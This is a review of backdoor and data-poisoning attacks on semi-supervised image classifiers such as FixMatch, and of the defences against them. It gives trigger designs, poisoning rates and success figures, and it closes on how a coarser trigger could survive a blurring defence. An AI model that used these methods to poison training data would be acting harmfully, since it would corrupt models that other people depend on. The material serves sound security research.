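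Attackers have more control when they poison CLIP, because they can write captions as well as supply images. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) describes attacks in which the added images have captions that describe the target class. These captions act as wrong labels, so the attacker doesn't need a chain of images to make the model produce one.

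*Phantom* (Knauer, Rieger and colleagues, 2024) introduces an untargeted attack on semi-supervised learning, in which a few manipulated unlabelled images disrupt the model's training as a whole rather than its prediction on one chosen image. Such an attack is harder to hide than a targeted one, because the victim can notice the loss of accuracy on ordinary test images.

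## How can unlabelled images plant a backdoor?

An attacker can plant a backdoor in FixMatch by adding the same faint pattern to a hundred or so ordinary pictures of the target class and leaving them unlabelled. The model labels these pictures correctly, but as it trains on them, it learns to associate the pattern with the class. It then assigns most other pictures with the pattern to that class too. With 0.2% of the training data poisoned, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured attack success rates of 88.1% to 97.1% against FixMatch on four datasets.

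A chain of blended images changes the prediction for one picture, which the attacker must choose before training. A backdoor also works on pictures taken later, but the attacker must be able to add the trigger to them. The researchers added it digitally. A pattern that covers the whole image is easy to add to an uploaded file but much harder to add to a scene that someone else photographs.

### Why earlier attacks failed

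In supervised learning, the classic backdoor attack adds a trigger to pictures of many different things and labels them all "horse". The pictures have only the trigger in common, so the model learns to associate it with the label.

Adding a small patch to images from many classes doesn't plant a backdoor if the attacker can't supply the labels. FixMatch will usually still label a truck with the patch in the corner as a truck, and a cat with the same patch as a cat. The patch then appears with many different labels and doesn't help to predict any of them.

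In *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web*, Feng and Li (2023) added their trigger to unlabelled images from several classes. The attack success rate against FixMatch was 8.79%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. When they added the trigger only to images of the target class, the rate was 97.12%. They also tracked the poisoned images from an older attack during a FixMatch run and found that the model gradually sorted them into their correct classes.

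In *DeHiB*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2021) had tried to get around the problem by making the model mislabel the poisoned images. Their attack adds a trigger and a small change to pictures from various classes. The change is meant to make the model assign the pictures to the target class, and the attacker calculates it by training a model on the victim's labelled images.

Shejwalkar and colleagues compared DeHiB with three attacks designed for supervised learning. The table shows attack success rates (%) on CIFAR-10 with 0.2% of the data poisoned.

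| Attack | MixMatch | ReMixMatch | UDA | FixMatch | FlexMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeHiB, with the victim's labelled images | 22.0 | 10.9 | 21.2 | 35.8 | 16.9 |
| DeHiB, without them | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Small squares | 9.1 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| Label-consistent | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Narcissus | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) attributes the first row of figures to the original DeHiB paper. But that row includes FlexMatch, which came out after DeHiB, so at least some of the figures must come from new runs.

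DeHiB's success rate against FixMatch fell from 35.8% to 0.9% when the attacker had a random sample of CIFAR-10 images instead of the victim's labelled set, even though the two sets were the same size. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute DeHiB's weakness to augmentation, because small calculated changes to an image stop working when it is cropped or recoloured. That explains why DeHiB is weak in general, but not why its success rate fell, since FixMatch used augmentation in both cases. The rate probably fell because models trained on different sets of 100 images make different mistakes, so a change calculated for one doesn't work on another.

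Feng and Li also point out that Yan and colleagues' attacks rely on the victim first training a model on the labelled images and only then adding the unlabelled ones. FixMatch normally uses both from the start, when the model's weights are still random. The attacks might therefore work better against a victim who trains in two stages.

The other three attacks poison only pictures of the target class, so the correct label is the one the attacker wants. They fail because augmentation often destroys small squares and disrupts the calculated patterns of Narcissus and the label-consistent attack.

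### How the model comes to rely on the trigger

Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that the poisoned images should come from the target class, and that the trigger should cover the whole image and survive augmentation.

Suppose the target class is "horse" and the attacker adds a faint grid to 100 horse pictures. Early in training, the model has learned only from the labelled images, none of which contain the grid. It recognises the poisoned pictures by the horses in them, and its confidence passes the threshold.

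FixMatch then trains on strongly augmented copies of these pictures with the pseudo-label "horse". The horses differ in colour, pose and background, and augmentation may hide their heads or legs, but the grid is much the same in every picture and some of it is nearly always visible. The model therefore learns to use the grid as an easy clue to the label. When the attacker later adds the grid to a picture of a truck, the model classifies the truck as a horse.

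All the pseudo-labels in this attack can be correct, because the poisoned images show horses. Even a perfect check of the pseudo-labels would therefore find no errors. Carlini's chain, by contrast, works only if the model mislabels the chosen image, and confirmation bias also starts from wrong labels.

Wang and colleagues describe the backdoor as a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but is unrelated to the label's meaning. Neural networks tend to learn simple features first, and a fixed pattern is simpler than the appearance of a horse. They found signs that the trigger and the natural features compete early in training, so a model that quickly learns to recognise horses may depend less on the grid.

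Shejwalkar and colleagues checked their explanation by following a FixMatch run on CIFAR-10, which numbers its classes from 0 to 9, with "horse" as 7. The average pseudo-label of the poisoned images rose towards 7 and the attack success rate rose later, as one would expect if the model first labels the images and then learns the trigger. The average is a crude measure, though, because equal numbers of frog (6) and ship (8) labels would also average 7.

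ReMixMatch, which uses soft labels, followed a similar course. It assigned low confidence to the target class at first, which Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute to distribution alignment. The attack began to work once that confidence rose. According to Wang and colleagues, the success rate tends to climb steeply within the first 5,000 steps, about 0.5% of a full FixMatch run.

### How well the attack works against FixMatch

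The table gives the main results for FixMatch, with accuracies and success rates in per cent. In each case, Shejwalkar and colleagues poisoned 0.2% of the training data and trained for 200,000 steps.

| Dataset | Labelled images | Poisoned images | Clean accuracy without attack | Clean accuracy with attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 100 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 88.1 |
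| SVHN | 100 | 150 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| STL-10 | 1,000 | 200 | 92.1 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 100 | 71.3 | 71.1 | 91.8 |

The CIFAR-10 and SVHN figures are medians of five runs, and the STL-10 figures are medians of three. The CIFAR-100 result comes from a single run, because training took six days.

Clean accuracy barely fell on any dataset, so a victim who tests the model on ordinary images would have no reason to suspect a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, it rose by 2.4 percentage points. This may well be chance, because FixMatch runs with few labels often differ by several points. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that the trigger gives the model an extra signal that helps it learn the target class, but in their own results, accuracy on that class rose only from 97.5% to 97.6%. The class makes up a tenth of the test images, so this adds about 0.01 points to overall accuracy, and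 the rest of the increase must come from the other nine classes.

A 0.2% share, or 100 images, is 2% of the target class on CIFAR-10 but 20% on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class. This may help explain why the attack worked so well on CIFAR-100, even though the model recognised only about half of the ordinary test images in the target class.

### Which target classes are easiest to attack?

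Most of the analysis on CIFAR-10 used "horse" as the target class. In shorter runs with each of the ten classes as the target, the success rate was above 60% for most classes. It was lower for birds and cats, the two classes the model recognised least well.

Carlini found almost the reverse with his chains, which worked best when the target class was bird or cat and worst when it was horse. A backdoor depends on the model recognising many different pictures of the target class, whereas a chain needs only one correctly classified picture, whose label then has to spread to a picture of something else. The label may spread more easily if the model often confuses the target class with others. But Carlini used only four starting images per class, so the contrast may be a coincidence.

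For frogs and ships, the success rate was only about 65%, although the model recognised both classes well. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that these classes are so easy to learn that the model doesn't rely on the grid. This explanation can't hold for every trigger, since Feng and Li targeted "ship" and reached a 97.12% success rate against FixMatch.

### Results for other methods

The same kind of grid worked against four other semi-supervised methods, though less consistently. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

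| Dataset | MixMatch | ReMixMatch | UDA | FixMatch | FlexMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.8 | 84.3 | 81.5 | 88.1 | 87.9 |
| SVHN | 83.7 | 51.1 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 50.1 |
| STL-10 | 86.2 | 82.2 | 57.1 | 92.4 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.8 | 97.1 | – | 91.8 | – |

Shejwalkar and colleagues write at one point that their attack's success rates exceed 80% in all cases, but four of the 18 rates in the table are between 49% and 58%. The UDA result on CIFAR-10 is stronger than it looks, because the attack needed only half as many poisoned images there as in the other cases.

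The table doesn't show which method is the most vulnerable. MixMatch had the highest success rate on CIFAR-10, but it trained with 4,000 labelled images, while the other methods had 100. It also had more labels than FixMatch on the other three datasets. The grid's brightness also varied between methods.

Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that ReMixMatch is harder to attack than FixMatch because it blends pairs of images, which makes the trigger fainter. But MixMatch also blends images, and the attack on it with an equally bright grid succeeded 96.8% of the time on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the attack succeeded more often against ReMixMatch than against the other two methods tested. Blending may offer some protection, but these results can't separate its effect from that of the extra labels.

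The number of labels had no simple effect on the attack's success rate. Shejwalkar and colleagues tried 50, 100, 250 and 500 labels. On CIFAR-10, the rate fell and then rose as they added labels, while on SVHN it rose and then fell. They had no explanation for this. Against FixMatch, the rate was nearly always above 90%, so a few hundred extra labels would not have protected the victim.

### Too few or too many poisoned images

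Shejwalkar and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned images from 0.1% to 0.5%. At the low end, nearly all the poisoned images got the target label, but there were too few to teach the model the trigger. At the high end, the attack weakened because some of the images got other labels.

It is unclear why more poisoned images lead to more wrong labels, since each one is still an ordinary picture of the target class with the same faint grid. Perhaps the model mislabels some poisoned images early on and begins to link the grid with the wrong class too. With more poisoned images, this mistaken link would have more influence on how the model labels the rest.

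The upper limit doesn't apply to every backdoor attack. Feng and Li poisoned 500 images, or 1% of CIFAR-10, and their attack on FixMatch succeeded 97.12% of the time. Connor and Emanuele also reported high success rates with 1% poisoned. The limit may depend on the type of trigger or the length of training. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran these FixMatch tests for only 50,000 steps, a quarter of the number in their main experiments, to save computation. With more training, the model might have corrected some of the stray labels.

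### Why harder images help, up to a point

Connor and Emanuele studied a different way to make the model depend on the trigger. They altered pictures of the target class to make them harder to classify, then added the trigger patch. If the object in a picture is hard to recognise, the patch becomes a more useful clue.

This idea comes from supervised learning, where the label stays the same however heavily the attacker alters the picture. In FixMatch, the alteration also affects the pseudo-label. Connor and Emanuele (2023) found in *Exploring Vulnerabilities of Semi-Supervised Learning to Simple Backdoor Attacks* that the attack worked best with moderate alterations. Its average success rate was then 93.6%, compared with 82.58% for supervised training, so the missing labels did not make FixMatch safer. Heavier alterations scattered the pseudo-labels over several classes, and the attack failed.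 The highest average success rate they reported was 96.9%.

A simplified calculation shows why there is a best level of difficulty. Suppose the trigger adds an amount w to the model's raw score for "horse", and let q be the probability of "horse" that the model gives to the strongly augmented copy of a poisoned image. The gradient on a raw score is the prediction minus the target, so the effect on w depends on the pseudo-label:

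- If the pseudo-label is "horse", training pushes w up in proportion to 1 − q.
- If it is any other class, training pushes w down in proportion to q.

Now take 100 poisoned images that all pass the confidence threshold. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Alteration | Images labelled "horse" | Images with other labels | Total push on w |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, with q = 0.97 | 0 | 100 × 0.03 = 3 |
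| Moderate | 90, with q = 0.60 | 10, with q = 0.20 | 90 × 0.40 − 10 × 0.20 = 34 |
| Heavy | 20, with q = 0.60 | 80, with q = 0.10 | 20 × 0.40 − 80 × 0.10 = 0 |

Without any alteration, the model already recognises the horses, so it learns little from these images and training pushes it only weakly towards relying on the trigger. Moderate alteration makes the model less certain about the strongly augmented copies but leaves most of the pseudo-labels intact, and this push becomes about eleven times as large. With heavy alteration, the effects of the images labelled "horse" and the images with other labels cancel out.

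The calculation leaves out the heavily altered images that fall below the threshold and so have no effect.

### The tipping point

In Connor and Emanuele's experiments, the attack success rate rose suddenly at the tipping point described earlier, when nearly all the poisoned images got the target label. The same simplified model shows how this can happen.

Suppose the model mistakes one of the altered horses for a deer, with a raw score for "deer" 3 points above the score for "horse". If the other classes have negligible scores, its confidence in "deer" is

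1 / (1 + exp(−3)) ≈ 0.953

This is just above the threshold of 0.95, so FixMatch trains on the picture as a deer and weakens the link between the trigger and "horse". Meanwhile, the poisoned images with the right label strengthen that link, and w grows. The picture then goes through three stages:

| Trigger's contribution w | Prediction | What FixMatch does with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.06 | Deer, confidence of at least 0.95 | Trains on it as "deer" |
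| From about 0.06 to 5.94 | Deer or horse, confidence below 0.95 | Ignores it |
| Above about 5.94 | Horse, confidence of at least 0.95 | Trains on it as "horse" |

Even a slight preference for "horse" is enough to stop this image from weakening the backdoor. Once w is large enough, the image helps strengthen it. Each image that makes this change causes w to grow faster, which leads more images to change.

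The same process can also create a backdoor to a class the attacker didn't intend. If the model first labels most of the poisoned images "deer", it learns to treat the trigger as evidence for "deer", and may relabel the remaining "horse" images as "deer" too. If no class has a clear lead, the trigger doesn't become strong evidence for any class.

A test image doesn't have to pass a threshold. In this model, a picture of a truck with the trigger is classified as a horse as soon as w exceeds the lead of "truck" over "horse". The backdoor can therefore work on some test images before every poisoned image has the target label.

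### Can a small patch be enough?

Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that a trigger has to cover the whole image, but patches have worked in other experiments. The table compares attacks on FixMatch that added patches to pictures of the target class. The range for Feng and Li covers three attacks that use the same patch but alter the pictures differently.

| Study | Dataset | Labelled images | Share poisoned | Attack success rate (%) |
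|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.2% | 10.1 |
| Feng and Li | CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 1% | 18.9–23.5 |
| Connor and Emanuele | CIFAR-10 | 250 | 1% | 93.6 |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | SVHN | 100 | 0.2% | 3.1 |
| Feng and Li | SVHN | 1,000 | 0.7% | 54.6–75.5 |

On CIFAR-10, Feng and Li poisoned the same share of the data as Connor and Emanuele and used a patch size that had worked well in that study, but their success rates were at least 70 percentage points lower. Some of Feng and Li's attacks also made the pictures harder to classify, so this difficulty can't fully explain the gap. The studies used different networks and patch positions, and Feng and Li had 16 times as many labels, which may have helped their model to recognise the pictures without the patch.

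Feng and Li's results on SVHN also contradict a simple rule about size. The patches worked far better against FixMatch on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, but their success rate against the five other methods tested was only about 6% to 10%.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested patches with far fewer poisoned images than the others, so their results show that a patch is a poor choice when the attacker can poison only 0.2% of the data, but not that a patch can never work. If a patch did work, the attacker might also be able to put it on a physical object, which would be difficult with a pattern that covers the whole image.

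### Later attacks

For their own attack, Feng and Li trained a network to produce a faint pattern for each picture instead of using a patch. The pattern is designed so that a model learns from the poisoned picture much as it would from an ordinary picture of the target class. The table shows the results, in per cent, against six semi-supervised methods. They poisoned 500 images, and used 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on SVHN.

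| Method | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success rate | SVHN, clean accuracy | SVHN, attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling | 89.15 | 91.17 | 92.16 | 66.31 |
| Π-Model | 87.05 | 90.24 | 91.83 | 75.78 |
| Mean Teacher | 90.43 | 88.70 | 93.40 | 69.76 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 86.90 | 87.13 | 93.05 | 28.71 |
| ICT | 93.54 | 94.54 | 95.21 | 45.27 |
| FixMatch | 93.83 | 97.12 | 97.03 | 79.59 |

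FixMatch was the most vulnerable method on both datasets, but the older methods were also quite vulnerable. Carlini's targeted attack had rarely worked against four of them, in experiments where they were at most about 60% accurate.

Virtual adversarial training was the hardest method to attack, especially on SVHN. Feng and Li think that training the model to resist small calculated changes to an image also weakens their pattern, because the pattern is a similar kind of change.

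Feng and Li call their attacker "zero-knowledge", but the attacker still needs to know something about the victim's data. In the main experiments, they designed the pattern using the victim's own dataset. In a more realistic test, they designed a pattern for attacking CIFAR-10 using CIFAR-100 plus pictures of the target class. The success rate against FixMatch fell only from 97.12% to 94.25%, so the attacker needs similar pictures but not the same ones. However, the two datasets are very alike, since both consist of small photographs of everyday things.

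The attack worked almost as well (96.89%) when some of the poisoned images were in the labelled set with their correct labels, so carefully checking the labels would not have stopped it.

Wang and colleagues borrowed another attack from self-supervised learning, which trains a network on images without any class labels. Its trigger is harder to see than the grid, particularly on bright backgrounds. With 0.2% of the data poisoned, they measured these attack success rates, in per cent:

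| Dataset | FixMatch | FlexMatch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.2 | 93.4 |
| SVHN | 84.6 | 86.4 |
| STL-10 | 91.5 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.3 | 76.4 |

With this trigger, attacks on FlexMatch succeeded 86.4% of the time on SVHN and 75.8% on STL-10, whereas the grid had succeeded only about half the time on both. If FlexMatch's changing thresholds offer any protection, it depends heavily on the attack.

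Wang and colleagues also tested the grid, but not all their figures are independent evidence. They say they reused some of Shejwalkar and colleagues' results, and the two groups' success rates against FixMatch on SVHN, STL-10 and CIFAR-100 are identical. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report 93.8% with 4,000 labels, while Shejwalkar and colleagues report 88.1% with 100. This suggests that the grid still works when the victim has many more labels. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* reports a success rate of up to 99.78% for this type of trigger without its defence.

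Researchers are also extending backdoors to training without any labels. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) poisons a small share of the unlabelled images used to train a network that sorts images into groups. The attacker can't change the training process but knows the network's design and training objective, which is more knowledge than Shejwalkar and colleagues assume an attacker has.

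## Which defences work, and at what cost?

In tests by their developers, two defences designed for semi-supervised learning, UPure and Backdoor Invalidator, cut the grid backdoor's success rate against FixMatch from over 90% to between 0% and 3.2%. Accuracy on clean data rose slightly or fell by less than two percentage points in seven of eight cases, and fell by almost six points in the other. Carlini's defence against chains of blended images found every poisoned image but doubled the training time. None of these tests included an attacker who knew the defence and tried to evade it.

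### Why older defences fit badly

Most defences against poisoning come from supervised learning, where every training image has a label and the victim can often set aside some clean data. A FixMatch user has a few trusted labels and many unchecked images.

Some defences search the training set for poisoned images. Connor and Emanuele point out that two well-known ones, activation clustering and spectral signatures, need training labels. Pseudo-labels are a poor substitute because they change during training. Wang and colleagues, who developed Backdoor Invalidator, add that semi-supervised learning removes some of the usual warning signs, such as a distinctive loss on poisoned images.

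Other defences repair the model after training, which usually requires clean data. Carlini notes that someone with a large clean dataset would probably not have needed semi-supervised learning.

### How older defences performed on FixMatch

Shejwalkar and colleagues tried four older defences against their grid backdoor:

- Fine-tuning continues training on clean labelled images, in the hope that the model forgets the trigger.
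- Fine-pruning removes units in the last convolutional layer that clean images don't activate, and then fine-tunes the rest of the network.
- Neural attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model and then trains the original to match the copy's internal activity.
- Anti-backdoor learning looks for images whose loss falls unusually fast during training, because a trigger is easy to learn. It then trains the model to do worse on those images.

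Two later studies repeated most of these tests. The table shows attack success rates for FixMatch on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy in brackets, all in per cent. The last column comes from *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning*, which introduced UPure.

| Defence | Shejwalkar and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | UPure experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 (93.5) | 93.8 (94.2) | 97.5 (92.8) |
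| Fine-tuning | 81.5 (92.9) | 86.5 (90.7) | 3.6 (92.4) |
| Fine-pruning | 82.6 (91.7) | 80.6 (91.5) | 95.0 (92.7) |
| Neural attention distillation | 64.0 (88.4) | 59.8 (86.5) | 3.3 (92.3) |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 89.3 (93.2) | 92.6 (94.4) | – |

Fine-pruning and anti-backdoor learning failed in every test. After Shejwalkar and colleagues pruned 80% of the units on SVHN, the backdoor still worked more than 80% of the time. Anti-backdoor learning failed because strong augmentation keeps the loss high on both poisoned and clean unlabelled images.

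The results for fine-tuning and distillation conflict across studies. In the first two studies, fine-tuning barely weakened the backdoor, and distillation left an attack success rate of about 60% while lowering clean accuracy by five to eight points. In the UPure experiments, both methods nearly removed the backdoor with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

The amount of clean data is one possible reason. The UPure experiments gave these defences 5% of the labelled data as extra clean images. If that means 5% of the full CIFAR-10 training set, they had 2,500 images, while Shejwalkar and colleagues used 100. But fine-tuning still failed for Wang and colleagues, who had 4,000 labelled images, so the learning rate or length of fine-tuning may matter more.

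Wang and colleagues' results are also less independent than they look. Their SVHN figures for the older defences are identical to those of Shejwalkar and colleagues. On STL-10, they report the same figures for these defences against two different attacks, which is probably a copying error.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested STRIP, which checks the images given to a trained model for triggers. It alters each image heavily and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as it should if a trigger determines the class. STRIP caught over 90% of images with the trigger for FixMatch on SVHN but failed completely on CIFAR-10. They explain that STRIP works only when the backdoor is very strong, as it was on SVHN.

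### Finding chains of blended images

Carlini designed his defences for his own attack, in which a label spreads along a chain of blended images. The simplest version of that attack is easy to detect. Every image in the chain is a weighted average of the two end images, so any three of them, treated as points in space, lie on a straight line. A program that sampled images at random and checked for such lines found the chain in under ten minutes on one graphics processor. This check doesn't work on chains made with an image generator, because the images between the ends aren't weighted averages of them.

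Carlini then tried agglomerative clustering, which starts with each image in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until even the closest pair is too far apart. Neighbouring images in a chain differ very little, so the whole chain ends up in one large group. Removing the largest group stopped the attack.

This defence depends on how the program measures the distance between images. Carlini compared them pixel by pixel, and he warns that an attacker could defeat the comparison by slightly recolouring or shifting the poisoned images. The defender would then need a better distance measure, which the attacker could try to defeat as well.

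### Watching which predictions change together

Carlini's second defence records the model's prediction for every unlabelled image after each epoch and looks for images whose predictions follow one another, rather than comparing the images themselves.

Many similar pictures influence the model's prediction for an ordinary picture of a frog. The prediction for an image in a poisoned chain depends mostly on its neighbours in the chain, so when the model starts to label one of them a frog, it soon labels the next one a frog too.

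Let fₖ(u) be the list of class probabilities for image u after epoch k, and let dₖ(u) = fₖ₊₁(u) − fₖ(u) be the change over the next epoch. With K recorded epochs, numbered from 0, the influence of image u on image v is

Influence(u, v) = Σₖ ‖dₖ(u) − dₖ₊₁(v)‖² + ‖f_(K−2)(u) − f_(K−1)(v)‖²

The sum runs from k = 0 to K − 3, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences over the classes. Despite the name, a low value means a strong influence, because v then repeats u's changes one epoch later.

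For example, suppose the model's probability of "frog" for three images develops as follows:

| Image | Epoch 0 | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| v | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| w | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Counting only this class, the influence of u on v is 0, because v copies u exactly one epoch later. For u and w, the changes to compare are (0.2, 0.3, 0.3) and (0, 0.1, 0.6), and the influence is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.18.

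Carlini scored each image by averaging this measure over the five images with the lowest values. Using two to ten images worked about as well. He tested the method on a FixMatch model trained on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels and 0.2% of the data poisoned. Clean images scored about 0.02 on average, while every poisoned image scored below 0.0002, and their average was 0.00003. The method also separated poisoned from clean images perfectly in further runs with FixMatch and MixMatch on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

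When the attack failed, the defence still found every poisoned image but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones, or about 50 images on CIFAR-10. Removing these clean images made no significant difference to accuracy. The clean images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of other photographs in CIFAR-10, so the model lost little by training without them.

The main drawback is time, because the victim has to train one model to find the poisoned images and then another without them. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the dataset's size. CIFAR-10 has 2.5 billion ordered pairs of images, while a billion scraped photographs would have 10¹⁸, so a defender would need a faster way to find each image's closest matches.

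Carlini expects that future attacks will probably defeat this defence too. An attacker might link the chain to many ordinary-looking images, so that its predictions no longer depend on only a few neighbours. He didn't test the method on backdoors, where it may work less well because a horse picture with a faint grid still resembles other horse pictures, and their predictions influence its own.

Connor and Emanuele suggest another defence based on changes during training, though they didn't test it. A defender could remove images whose pseudo-labels change suddenly. The pseudo-labels of many poisoned images do this at the tipping point in their attack, but those of some difficult clean images probably do too.

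### UPure: disturbing the fine detail

UPure alters every unlabelled image before training, so it doesn't have to find the poisoned ones. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies represent gradual changes across the image, and high frequencies represent details that change from one pixel to the next. The grid trigger consists largely of fine detail, while the shape of a horse depends more on the low frequencies.

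For each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, the transform produces a 32 by 32 table of numbers. UPure changes the 16 by 16 block in one corner that holds the highest frequencies, and then converts the table back into an image. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* compares three ways of changing the block, using FixMatch on CIFAR-10:

| Change to the high frequencies | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
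|---|---|---|
| None | 92.80 | 97.54 |
| Set them to zero | 90.52 | 0.72 |
| Replace them with those of a labelled image | 88.86 | 0.00 |
| Add random noise | 91.05 | 0.00 |

Adding noise gave the best balance, and the main experiments used that version. The next table shows its results for FixMatch against the grid, as percentages averaged over three runs with 0.2% of the data poisoned.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, UPure | Attack success rate, no defence | Attack success rate, UPure |
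|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.80 | 91.05 | 97.54 | 0.00 |
| SVHN | 97.61 | 96.49 | 98.76 | 0.00 |
| STL-10 | 91.84 | 91.22 | 99.56 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.44 | 71.04 | 99.24 | 0.00 |

UPure reduced the attack success rate most for FlexMatch on STL-10, from 99.78% to 0%. It was less successful with ReMixMatch, leaving an attack success rate of 29.62% on CIFAR-10 and cutting clean accuracy from 72.60% to 61.82% on CIFAR-100.

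The rates of 0.00% in the FixMatch results are surprisingly low. On CIFAR-10, this rate means that the model put none of the 9,000 test images from other classes in the target class, even through ordinary error, although these models misclassified about 9% of ordinary test images. When the same researchers trained FixMatch with UPure on unpoisoned data, the rate was 0.33%, or about 30 images.

It is also unclear why the noise works so well. Its reported signal-to-noise ratio implies that it typically changed pixel values by only about 1.4 levels out of 255, while the grid had an intensity of 30, so the poisoned images must still have contained most of the grid. Setting the high frequencies to zero removes more of the grid but was slightly less effective at stopping the attack.

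UPure may also reduce accuracy more than the main results suggest. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, FixMatch with UPure was only 87.96% accurate, about three points lower than on poisoned data. Poisoning is unlikely to improve a model by that much, so the difference may come from the normal variation between runs with few labels.

### Backdoor Invalidator: blurring, exclusion and mixing

Backdoor Invalidator has three parts and changes both the images and the training method. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it reduced the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 1.8%.

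The first is a Gaussian filter, which blurs the training images by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. This weakens fine patterns such as the grid.

The second is complementary learning, in which the model learns which classes an image does not belong to. The chance of giving an unlabelled image the label "not class j" is

(1 − qⱼ) × σ

where qⱼ is the predicted probability of class j, and σ is the share of unlabelled images for which the predictions on the weak and strong copies agree. If σ is 0.5 and the prediction is 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for horse, the chance of "not cat" is 15%, that of "not dog" 40% and that of "not horse" 45%. An image can get several of these labels or none. Early in training, σ is low and the model makes few such judgements.

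Wang and colleagues argue that a model can easily link a trigger to one class but has more difficulty using it to rule out all the others. The method also slows learning, which may be partly why it works.

After this first stage, Backdoor Invalidator restores the ordinary pseudo-label loss and adds its third part, which blends unlabelled images with labelled ones. The labelled image always has at least half the weight. If a labelled horse has a weight of 0.7 and a bird picture with the trigger has 0.3, the blend's label is 70% horse and 30% bird. Over many blends, the trigger appears with every class, so it no longer helps much to predict the target class.

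The table shows what each part contributed when FixMatch was tested against the grid. Each cell gives the attack success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets, both in per cent.

| Parts used | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 (94.2) | 91.8 (71.1) |
| Blur | 8.9 (92.6) | 11.2 (59.4) |
| Complementary learning | 1.2 (86.4) | 0.2 (53.1) |
| Mixing | 26.7 (93.9) | 53.8 (70.4) |
| Blur and complementary learning | 0.4 (84.1) | 0.3 (51.3) |
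| All three | 2.5 (93.4) | 3.2 (65.4) |

Of the three parts, complementary learning protected best against the backdoor but reduced accuracy the most. Adding the mixing stage restored much of the lost accuracy but made the backdoor slightly more effective.

With all three parts, the attack success rate was 0.5% on SVHN and 1.2% on STL-10, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than without the defence. On CIFAR-100, the defence lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points, although Wang and colleagues say in their summary that it doesn't sacrifice clean accuracy. They acknowledge the trade-off later and suggest that blurring removes useful detail from small images.

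The defence also lowers accuracy when labels are scarce, which is when semi-supervised learning is most useful. With four labels per class on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy with the defence was 78.1%. FixMatch reached about 86% to 89% with the same number of labels in the original experiments, which had no defence and no poisoning.

More poisoning weakened the protection somewhat. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate rose from 2.5% to 7.6% as the poisoned share of the data rose from 0.2% to 5%. On CIFAR-100, it reached 21.3% when the attacker poisoned every image in the target class.

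Blurring alone would be a much simpler defence, but how much it lowers accuracy is uncertain. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 1.6 points, while a Gaussian filter lowered it by 28 points in the UPure experiments. Wang and colleagues had 40 times as many labels and also blurred the labelled images. In the UPure experiments, the model had to learn from sharp labelled images and blurred unlabelled ones, which may have made the task harder.

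### Does a pre-trained network help?

Wang and colleagues also compared a model that started from random weights with one pre-trained on clean ImageNet images. The pre-trained model was much less vulnerable to the grid, especially in the first 100,000 steps, because it could already recognise many natural features and so relied less on the trigger.

Connor and Emanuele's attack remained highly effective against pre-trained networks. It made the poisoned images harder to recognise, which may have cancelled out the advantage of good features. Pre-training isn't a reliable defence on its own, though it is useful for other reasons and adds little work if someone else has already done it.

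### Could an attacker get around these defences?

UPure and the blur in Backdoor Invalidator both target fine patterns, which the known attacks use as triggers. But an attacker who knows about the defence could choose a coarser trigger.

Suppose a trigger brightens some pixels in a row by 30 levels, and a blur replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. The table shows how the blur changes two repeating patterns.

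| Pattern | Before the blur | After the blur |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel on, one off | 30, 0, 30, 0, 30, 0, 30, 0 | 15, 15, 15, 15, 15, 15, 15, 15 |
| Four pixels on, four off | 30, 30, 30, 30, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 22.5, 30, 30, 22.5, 7.5, 0, 0, 7.5 |

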